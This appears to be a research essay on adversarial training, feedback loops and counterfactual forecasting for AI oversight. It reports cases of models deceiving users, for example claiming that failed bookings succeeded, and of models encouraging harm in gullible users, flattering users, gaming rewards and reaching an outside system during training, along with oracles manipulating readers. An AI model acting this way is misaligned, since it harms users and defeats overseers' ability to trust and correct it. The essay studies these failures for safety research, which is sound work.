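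Although the rewards had settled, the attacker had come to rely on a narrow set of approaches, and the defender remained fairly weak on the Do Anything Now benchmark. Even training against a larger attacker reduced successful attacks on that benchmark only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks may be the cause. Steady rewards can mean that the two models have adapted to each other, while the defender could still be vulnerable to other attacks.

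Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, investigated why attacks become less varied. The study ran three versions of the training for 24 rounds. One trained both models, one froze the defender, and one trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava measured how much attacks on the same request differed, with the untrained attacker set at 1. After 12 rounds, diversity was 0.89 with both models training, 0.50 with a frozen defender, and nearly 1 with the slower attacker. After 24 rounds, the figures were 0.55, 0.52 and 0.71.

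Training the defender delayed the narrowing of attacks but didn't prevent it. In the last four rounds with both models training, more than four-fifths of attacks began with the same four words. Slower updates didn't prevent the narrowing either. The most likely cause is that the reward counted only success. Some kinds of attack worked better from the beginning, and training kept reinforcing them.

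The attacker was under little pressure to change its attacks. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were more likely to succeed than others, and this advantage did not noticeably shrink after the defender trained on some of those successes. In the last four rounds, 57% to 65% of training attacks still beat the current defender. Old weaknesses could hardly return, because the defender had never really fixed them. The defender trained for only about 12 steps per update, and a better-trained one might have forced the attacker to change its attacks. Tava also ran each version only once, and two versions with identical settings diverged before the defender's first update.

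Adversarial training may not always narrow the attacker's range of attacks. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator together, reports that its attacker became 20% to 50% more effective while keeping its attacks diverse.

### Keeping old attackers

The benchmark results for jointly trained models don't show whether a defender loses old defences during training. To find out, researchers would have to test the final defender against attackers saved earlier in the same run.

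Some methods build such a safeguard into training. In computer network defence, *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) draws 20% of each training batch from a store of past attacks so that the defender doesn't forget them. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) saves every version of both sides, because training only against the latest attacker can reopen old weaknesses. It then chooses opponents mainly to target each side's current weaknesses, but gives every earlier version some chance of selection.

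Their defender is a set of written rules for a guardrail, a model that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. The attacker reads every rejection and adapts. After four rounds of training on each side, they froze the rules and tested them on new tasks against a different attacker model, which could also adapt to rejections. The guardrail reduced the attack success rate from 78.4% to 14.1%. This is good evidence that the guardrail is robust to a later attacker that can adapt, but it doesn't show how much the saved opponents contributed.

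### What this means for an adversary that forecasts

These experiments are most relevant to the cumulative reading of Hubinger's penalty, where the adversary searches for the current model's worst failure in each round. Redwood's results support the hope that repaired weaknesses stay repaired when developers keep the old attacks. Tava's results point to the risk that the adversary will keep proposing variations on whatever worked before. A low penalty would then show only that the model handles those variations.

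Paulus and colleagues' mathematics also suggests when developers could do without a forecast of deployment. They consider an idealized defender that can choose its response to every possible prompt separately. Its best response to each prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the game has a single equilibrium and the defender doesn't need to know the mix of attacks. But the mix matters for a real network, because its capacity and training time are limited and what it learns about one prompt affects its answers to others. The mix also matters when the same words could come from someone with a harmful or a harmless purpose. A wrong forecast can do less harm as a model comes closer to behaving acceptably on every input.

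But the attackers in these experiments are rewarded for failures they can produce now. They can't show a model the factors of RSA-2048, and they never estimate how likely a situation is to arise after release. Because they make no forecasts, their proposals can't make a forecast wrong, and they gain nothing by making one come true. Convergence between two models in joint training is therefore no evidence that a forecasting overseer would converge too, and cycling between them wouldn't show that the overseer's forecasts must oscillate.

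A direct test would combine Sinha and colleagues' design with attackers who can respond. Researchers could make several different forecasts of future attacks, train a separate model on each, and have new attackers target every model. They could then check whether the attacks on each model matched the forecast it was trained on. This would also roughly measure part of the distribution map.

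## Have such loops been observed in experiments and deployed systems?

Researchers have mostly tested the loop in parts. In a simulation they can observe the whole loop, but they have to assume how people react to the model. Deployed systems involve real people, but researchers can usually observe only how people affect the model or how the model affects people, not both.

### Learners that change their own data

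*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. For example, a collision warning causes this kind of shift when it makes drivers brake, as its designers intended. By contrast, a crash predictor trained on summer data faces ordinary distribution shift when it snows.

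The shift is less welcome when a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A stop-gradient has this effect. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal the incentive without changing how the learner is scored.

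The change was an outer loop called population-based training. Several learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still corrects only its current errors, but the outer loop selects learners by their later results, so it can favour those that made their later data easier.

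Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the current squared error. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other's variance drops to zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, so it reduces total error in the long run if it removes a variance above 0.25.

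The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that each learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the learners to maximize only their immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

Without the outer loop, ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. With population-based training, they often sacrificed current performance for later gains, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent. A different outer loop, which maximized total reward over several steps, had the same effect. Q-learning sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The likely reason is that a learner that is cooperating now was probably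 also cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation appears to earn more than it does. These results support the earlier warnings about Q-learning and about selecting models by their total error.

The proposed remedy was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

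It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where placing an article at the top increased readers' interest in its topic and made readers who liked it more likely to return. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained this way caused more shift only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that they caused less, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive.

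This simulation contains the full loop, since recommendations change the readers and the changed readers supply the next training data. But Krueger and colleagues programmed how the readers react, so the experiment is good evidence that a training method can amplify such a loop but does not measure how strongly real readers respond.

### Language models trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process with the updated model. They used 128,000 opening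 situations in all.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted it to. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour too.

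In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. In a later version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users did, and their background details implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to treat everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity were the same as before training. An average over all users can therefore look fine while a small group receives much worse treatment.

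Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This result fits Christiano's warning that developers may train away only the failures they can see.

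The loop here runs through training data, since the model influences the ratings that train its next version. The loop is incomplete because the user population stays fixed. No user leaves, learns to distrust the model, or arrives with new requests because of what the model did in an earlier round. The advice task comes closest to an induced shift. In that task, the model persuades a hesitant user to do something harmful, the simulation gives the user a good experience, and the user rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers call that setup unrealistic.

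### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, OpenAI withdrew a deployed model after a similar problem. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

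The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report how much each change contributed. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, but we can't tell from this case whether they would have caused it alone.

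The checks before release also depended on users' approval. The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that training had just rewarded.

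In this case, users influenced the model through both the training data and the release decision. To complete the loop, the sycophantic model would also have had to change what users asked or how they rated answers, and a later model would have had to train on those questions or ratings. OpenAI published no measurement of this, and it withdrew the update within days.

There are hints that models also change how people use them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first statement, acknowledges that the company had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its longer account, OpenAI adds that people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Better models may have caused this change in the deployment distribution, but so may growing familiarity with chatbots or friends' recommendations.

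In separate work, OpenAI had AI judges search past conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain misconduct by the model. This is weak evidence that a model affects its users within a conversation. A distressing subject could also explain the correlation, by both upsetting the user and making a bad answer more likely.

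### Retraining on what earlier models made

Image generators can form a more direct loop, because one model's pictures can become the next model's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (ICML 2025) studies this loop when someone also selects which pictures to keep. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten equally common classes. When the selection followed ordinary preferences, each retrained generator produced more airplanes, the most preferred class.

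A toy calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose users see two generated images at a time and keep an airplane whenever there is one. If a share p of the generated images are airplanes, their share of the kept images is

1 − (1 − p)².

The share of airplanes rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and then 97%. At the fixed point, the generator makes only airplanes. If half of every training set consists of real photographs, and a tenth of those show airplanes, the share settles at about 32%. If only a tenth of the set is real, it settles at about 90%. Real data therefore moves the fixed point back towards the original mix, but a small amount doesn't move it far.

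The experiments are consistent with this. Adding real images moved the generated images back towards the real mix. But when an attacker used a gradient-based method to choose how to tamper with the selection, a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend the generator.

This is the most complete loop of the four cases, because each model's output trains its successor. However, the experiment used a preference score instead of real users, and its generators trained on far more of their predecessors' output than a language model's developer would probably allow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining converges if generated data are a small enough share of the training data. That proof may describe deployed models better than this experiment does.

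### Text about AI that shapes later AI

A model can also affect its successors through what people write about it. If much of the text on the web describes AI systems that deceive people and resist being switched off, a language model trained on that text may behave the same way when told it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. All four trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the text about AI differed. The first model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced most writing about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures, with other text. The third and fourth trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed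 AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

The models then answered 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help with many possible goals. For 2,671 questions, the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect extended to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chatbot training.

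| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence for the harmful direction is mixed. Removing the text about AI made a clear difference, but the filter also removed neutral writing, so the model may have known too little about AI to see why the misaligned option was attractive. Adding bad examples raised the misalignment rate by only six points, and not at all on questions without matching documents. After all four models went through the same chatbot training, the one with the extra bad examples was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to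 train away. In other runs, where they added the bad examples later, the increase lasted.

The good examples had a larger and more consistent effect. After chatbot training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Much of the benefit remained when the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of the training before chatbot training. However, the tests used forced choices and small models, with a single training run for each condition. A model that picks the right option in such a test might act differently with real tools.

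*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study of how misconduct spreads from one task to others. In that study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that broad misalignment could emerge under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training made the model safe on chat-like prompts, but the model remained misaligned when working as an agent. Adding documents that broke the association between gaming a reward and being bad removed the problem. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that their good examples did not prevent a similar spread of misalignment from narrow training on unsafe data. What a document teaches about a particular kind of conduct may therefore matter more than how favourably it portrays AI.

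This evidence shows that text influences models through training data. For a loop to exist, a released model's conduct must also change what people write. That certainly happens to some extent, since journalists covered the security incidents of 2026 at length. But the text that Tice and colleagues removed included stories about machines like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A model could learn to misbehave from such fiction even if no real model had misbehaved first, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fiction from the effect of writing about real models.

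### New models on old conversations

OpenAI's simulated deployments come closest to measuring the distribution map on real traffic. To tell apart the two sources of error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues made two comparisons:

- **Changed inputs.** GPT-5.4 answers conversations recorded with GPT-5.2, and then conversations recorded during its own deployment, in the same simulator. The model and the simulator are identical, so a difference in its rate of misconduct comes from the conversations.
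- **Unrealistic simulation.** The researchers compare GPT-5.4's simulated answers to conversations from its own deployment with the answers it really gave. Here the conversations come from the same period, so a difference comes from the simulator.

The first comparison found only a modest effect, but it measures misconduct rates, not the conversations themselves. If many users moved from homework to programming and the model misbehaved equally often in both, the comparison would show no shift.

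The recorded conversations also contain the old model's replies, so some of the shift happens within a conversation. A user who receives a vague answer asks a follow-up question that a clear answer would have made unnecessary. The simulation leaves out what the user would have said next, but in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

The forecasts had a mixed record. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 answers, and the simulation had predicted 198. The assumption of no change did well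 overall partly because GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories.

WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, gives a rough idea of what happens over a longer period. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. A companion post by OpenAI describes the same exercise with five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each answering about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The larger error with WildChat suggests that inputs drift over several generations of models, but its volunteers may also differ from ChatGPT's users in ways unrelated to time.

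These studies measure how people change their inputs in response to a release, which is only half of the loop. They don't trace the changed conversations into the training of a later model.

### Separating the model's effect from other changes

Comparing inputs before and after a release doesn't separate the model's influence from the effects of the news, the season and other changes. Running two models at the same time removes much of this problem. Suppose a developer gives a new model to a random half of its users and keeps the old one for the rest, and medical questions start at 1% of messages in both groups. Two months later they make up 3% with the new model and 2% with the old one. One percentage point of the rise in the new model's group would have happened anyway, and the other is due to the new model.

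OpenAI already runs small A/B tests before releases and looks at usage patterns in them, so a developer could measure this without much new infrastructure. But comparing the two groups misses effects that reach both. An attacker who discovers a jailbreak on the new model may publish it, and others will then try it on the old one. Text that the new model puts on the web can end up in the training data of every later model. Random assignment is therefore better suited to measuring changes in individual users' habits than effects that spread through attackers or shared training data.

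*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for simpler models that doesn't need two groups of users. The test switches the predictions back and forth and checks whether the inputs change with them. A bank, for example, could approve every applicant below a certain income and reject everyone above it, then swap the two rules after 1,000 applications. If applications keep growing in whichever group the bank is currently approving, its decisions are driving the change, because an outside cause such as a recession would not reverse direction every time the bank swapped its rules.

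The researchers tried this test on simulated streams of 100,000 inputs, repeating each setting 50 times. The test usually detected strong loops and often missed weak ones. When there was no loop, it raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this low, but with their statistical threshold of 0.01, we would expect only one or two false alarms per hundred runs. Slow outside changes can also make the test give a wrong result if they happen to match its schedule.

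They compared it with two standard drift detectors. One monitors the inputs and detected most shifts caused by a simple classifier, but input monitoring can't distinguish these from shifts with other causes. The other monitors the model's errors and missed all the shifts, because a self-fulfilling loop can make a model more accurate.

Once a model reaches a stable state, its inputs stop changing, so a detector that looks for change finds nothing, even though a different model would receive different inputs. A developer who sees steady traffic therefore can't rule out that the model influences it, and may have to change the model's behaviour deliberately to find out.

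Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with a confirmed loop, so they added artificial loops to real records. Their test detected these loops almost perfectly in data on water quality and loans, except when the loop was very weak. It failed completely on credit-card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. Determined attacks on a language model are probably even rarer. The test also requires some deliberately wrong predictions. A shop might accept these for film recommendations, but a developer could hardly accept them for requests to build a weapon.

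## Does asking about a counterfactual deployment break the loop?

The commenter who objected that Hubinger's deployment distribution depends on training also suggested that the overseer could forecast what would happen if developers stopped training and released the current model. This removes the circularity from each forecast, but training still consists of many successive forecasts, and developers can rarely check any of them.

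### What the overseer would forecast

Let θ_t be the model's parameters after t training updates, and θ_T its parameters when training ends. At step t, the adversary proposes a pseudo-input α. If "deploy" means the release of the finished model, the overseer has to estimate

P(α(x) | x ∼ D(θ_T)).

The proposal can change this probability, because it affects the updates that lead to θ_T. Counterfactual deployment replaces the target with

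P(α(x) | x ∼ deploy, do(release θ_t)) = P(α(x) | x ∼ D(θ_t)).

The "do" is notation from causal inference for setting a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Here the overseer imagines that developers stop training and release θ_t. Those parameters already exist when the adversary makes its proposal, so D(θ_t) is the same whether the adversary proposes A, B or nothing. Boeken and colleagues call a target *forecast-invariant* if its distribution doesn't depend on the forecast, and D(θ_t) qualifies as long as the proposal affects the world only through training. If attackers could read the proposal, the separation condition would fail, and the forecast could again change what it predicts.

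In the earlier example with two pseudo-inputs, the adversary would now propose A until training had dealt with it, and then B. The overseer could no longer give A a low score on the grounds that later rounds will deal with it, because the hypothetical world has no later rounds.

The overseer should also treat the release as an intervention, not as evidence about why it happened. If it learned that developers had really released a half-trained model, it might infer that a rival had pressured them into it or that someone had stolen the model. Those circumstances would bring unusual inputs of their own. The "do" means that the overseer should ignore the reasons for the release and consider only its consequences. Developers must still specify how long the imagined deployment lasts, since a model that waits until 2030 to misbehave would look harmless in a forecast of its first month.

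### Each question has an answer, but the sequence may not settle

After the next update, the present model is θ_{t+1}, so the overseer needs a new forecast. Training then goes as follows:

1. The overseer forecasts D(θ_t), the inputs that the present model would receive.
2. Developers train the model to do well on that forecast, which gives θ_{t+1}.
3. The overseer forecasts D(θ_{t+1}), and so on.

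This is repeated retraining with data from forecasts instead of real releases. (If developers make only one small update per forecast, it is repeated gradient descent, where smaller steps can sometimes prevent oscillation.) The sequence settles quickly if inputs respond weakly to the model, as in the coin example. Even though every question has a correct answer, the sequence may never settle if inputs respond abruptly, as in the example that alternates between 0 and 1.

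If the sequence settles, the last forecast is about the model that developers release, and it comes true. The model is then performatively stable. But Treutlein and Hudson warn that training with a stop-gradient may reach a harmful fixed point, and the same warning applies here because the question also treats the inputs as given.

Using forecasts makes the rounds much cheaper, since a developer could ask for thousands of them during a single training run. The drawback is that real data correct a developer's mistakes and forecasts don't. Suppose each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by k, and a faulty forecast shifts the result of each round by up to e. The errors can then add up to

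e + ke + k²e + … = e/(1 − k).

The sequence may end up 2e from the stable model when k = 0.5, and 10e away when k = 0.9. Stronger feedback therefore means that the same forecasting error can leave the sequence further from the stable model, even when the sequence still settles.

### Forecasts about a model that nobody will release

Until training ends, each forecast describes the inputs of a model that developers don't intend to release. For example, a chatbot halfway through training might still fail at long programming jobs. If developers released it now, users would soon give it few such jobs, perhaps 2% of its inputs. The finished chatbot can do these jobs, and they make up 20% of its inputs. Suppose the chatbot secretly disables a test in 1% of long jobs. The overseer would estimate the risk at 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 per input, but if training didn't change the habit, the finished chatbot's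 risk would be 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The penalty halfway through training is therefore ten times too small, even though the overseer answered its question correctly.

The size of this error depends on how much training remains and how strongly people respond to changes in the model. If the distribution map has sensitivity ε, the distance between D(θ_t) and D(θ_T) is at most ε times the distance between θ_t and θ_T. The error therefore shrinks towards zero as training ends. It is also small throughout training for situations that have little to do with the model, such as the publication of the factors of RSA-2048.

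OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations is mildly encouraging, because changing the inputs had only a modest effect on the forecasts. But both were finished models from the same series. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do or has access to. New tools and connections to other services can change how people use a model, and a training run may add several of these in its second half.

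The last forecasts are the most accurate, but training may not be able to fix every problem at that stage. Hubinger needed the acceptability check to work before the model became deceptive, which may happen well before training ends. Early forecasts are therefore the most needed for preventing deception, but they are also the most likely to describe the wrong deployment.

### Too few outcomes to learn from

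A forecaster usually improves by comparing its forecasts with what happened. If an overseer makes 10,000 forecasts during a training run and developers release only the final model, at most one forecast describes a release that took place. Five such runs would give five outcomes for 50,000 forecasts.

Those five outcomes are also a biased sample, because they all come from finished models that passed their tests. The overseer would never see what happens when developers release a half-trained model or one they considered too dangerous. It would have to extrapolate from safe models to unsafe ones, where mistakes matter most.

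*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) lists a version of this problem as an open question. A forecaster may need to know how the world would respond to each of its possible answers, but it can observe only the response to the answer it gives. The commenter under Hubinger's post also left open whether counterfactual forecasts would be harder or easier to make than ordinary ones. Counterfactual forecasts are easier in that the overseer doesn't have to foresee the rest of training, but they are much harder to check.

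### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to obtain real outcomes for a different counterfactual, in which nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, a system so capable that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

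1. The oracle answers a question about some future quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone may read the answer. With a small probability, the answer stays hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. If people may read the answer, the oracle first shuts down with a reward of zero.
4. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

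With o for the answer, S for the score and E for the erasure, the expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't influence F. It therefore does best by reporting the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. Manipulating readers can't increase its reward, because the reward is always zero when someone reads the answer.

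If developers withhold answers 1% of the time, 10,000 questions yield about 100 scored ones, which is enough to estimate the frequency of a common event. If the event happens 10% of the time, an estimate from 100 cases will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. But if it happens once in 1,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear among the 100.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company's profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

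The company would make 6 if nobody saw the prediction, so the oracle correctly learns to answer 6. But once people read that answer, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only published prediction that would come true is 10.5. The design removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but the answer they get describes what would have happened if nobody had read it.

### Can the oracle's method train the overseer?

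The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, while the overseer predicts what would happen if developers released the model now. Withholding a forecast makes the first condition true but not the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Hiding the answer is useful there only if someone still tries the treatment when the answer is erased. Similarly, to score the overseer's forecast, developers would have to pause training and release the model as it stands. Scoring 100 forecasts out of 10,000 would require 100 releases of unfinished models, some of which the overseer might consider dangerous.

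Developers could instead withhold a forecast from training, continue without it, and score it against the final deployment. This avoids the extra releases but changes the question to one about the finished model. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that after withholding an answer, developers must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first may predict the second's answer and its effects. Adversarial training does something very similar in every round. If developers withhold a proposal to train against disabled monitoring, the adversary will probably make the same proposal in the next round. To remove the proposal's influence, they would have to withhold it for the rest of the run, which would leave a known weakness in the model.

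Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people already believe are safe. Since people always read the oracle's answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, where giving the best answer does not stop it from being the best. This test is also useful when applied to an adversary, which only has to find the worst pseudo-input. "The factors of RSA-2048" probably passes, if it is the worst pseudo-input to begin with. "The monitoring has been disabled" fails in the earlier example, because proposing it made another pseudo-input worse.

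### Objections and replies

Heitzig mainly objects that the counterfactual premise is false. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong world. The same objection applies to counterfactual deployment, since developers ask what would happen without further training and then keep training.

I think this objection is much stronger for some uses than for others. A developer choosing what to fix next wants to know what would go wrong if nobody fixed anything, just as a doctor wants to know what would happen to a patient without treatment. But to decide whether to release the finished model, a developer needs to forecast what will happen, and the two questions have the same answer only once training has stopped.

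Heitzig would keep the question about the real world and change the form of the answer. Several forecasts may come true, which leaves the oracle free to choose among them, so Heitzig has it report a range fixed by a rule that leaves it no choice. In the earlier example, forecasts of about 15%, 50% and 85% for an organized attack would all come true. The range runs from the probability of an attack with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. This holds if a higher forecast never makes an attack less likely, and if attackers respond to a range no more extremely than to the individual figures in it. If the chance of an attack were 40% with no forecast, the oracle would report "15% to 40%". A broader version of the rule includes every forecast that would come true, but "15% to 85%" would give developers very little information.

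In a comment on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Alex Turner pointed out that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable oracle might tamper with it. The post's author replied that the risk seems much smaller if developers keep the answer in isolated storage and compare it with the outcome by a simple calculation. But the author came to see a harder problem, which is that developers would need a model that tries to predict the outcome while ignoring any way it could change it. The author called this a rather unnatural kind of agent. Scoring hidden answers removes the reward for manipulating the outcome, but it can't guarantee that training produces a model with no tendency to do so.

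Another commenter described what happens when several groups use counterfactual oracles for the same event. When one group withholds its answer, the others may still publish theirs, so the oracles can learn from each other's influence. If two companies each withhold 1% of their forecasts independently, both forecasts are withheld in only one case in 10,000. For 99 of every 100 scored answers, the other company's forecast is public. The companies could fix this by using the same random draw, but competitors would have to agree to do so.

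A milder version of the idea is close to ordinary practice. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano proposes that people label a random sample of cases after the system has acted on them, and that developers keep training on those labels. If the system can't predict which cases people will label, it can't behave differently on them, so good behaviour on the sample is evidence of good behaviour overall. Christiano expected this method to be overkill in most cases and saw it mainly as a check that a robust method exists. Random sampling works well for common failures, but a 1% sample will probably miss a failure that happens only a few times.

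### Real data from limited releases

Developers could get some of the missing outcomes by releasing models to a few people at a time. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes how companies already do this. In a *shadow deployment*, a new model answers live requests, but users never see its answers. In a *canary release*, a small fraction of users get the new model, and the company compares its quality, speed and cost with the old model's.

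Shadow deployments can't measure the feedback loop because users respond only to the old model, so the new one receives the old model's inputs, as in OpenAI's simulation. A canary release lets some users react to the new model. If developers chose those users at random, they could also test how much less accurate the forecasts are because they describe the wrong model. For example, they could give one group the model from three-quarters of the way through training and another group the finished model. The difference between the two groups' inputs would show how much the last quarter of training changes what people send. Developers would first have to be confident that the unfinished version was safe enough to release.

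Even a well-run trial can mislead if the effect depends on how many people have the model. Suppose the navigation app from the concert example shows its 20-minute forecast to only 1% of the 2,000 drivers, and the others stay on the main road. Those 20 drivers all take the small road, and the drive takes them 20 minutes and 12 seconds. The forecast is off by only 12 seconds, but if everyone saw it, the drive would take 40 minutes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a driver's travel time depends on what the app recommends to other drivers, so the result for one driver can't be separated from the rest.

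*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap between a sample and the whole population, such as an app's existing users and everyone who might use it. In the worst case it considers, the model's predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-negating in the population, as in the traffic trial. The paper proves bounds on a model's error under such effects and finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Retraining on data the model has already influenced can improve those bounds, so developers needn't discard those data.

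A small trial of a language model would probably miss much of the response from attackers, who have less reason to spend weeks on a model that few people can use. A jailbreak also spreads further once everyone can try it. A short trial leaves little time for users to form new habits or for the model's text to reach later training data.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%, and it would be the same in a real trial of that size. They suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to cause misconduct, then correcting the estimate for the bias this introduces. Oversampling wouldn't reveal a danger that depends on a new tool if none of the old conversations involve anything like it. A limited release could include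 the tool, but it would expose real people to the risk.

### Counting everything after now as deployment

The commenter also suggested a variant in which "deployment" means any moment after now, including the rest of training. This is appealing because a model can cause harm during training, before any release. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent reached an outside system during a training run. An overseer that imagines training has stopped would leave such events out of its forecast.

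The commenter thought this variant might be equivalent to counterfactual deployment. That depends on which model the later inputs belong to. The commenter's intuition was that "you only get one action", because each action changes the world, which then changes you. On that view, each update creates a new model, and the overseer is responsible only for what the present model does before the next update. The present proposal can't affect the inputs that model receives before then, so the loop disappears from each forecast. The result is again a form of repeated retraining, but with a very short horizon. An overseer that looked only one step ahead would give almost no weight to the factors of RSA-2048, since they are very unlikely to appear in the next input.

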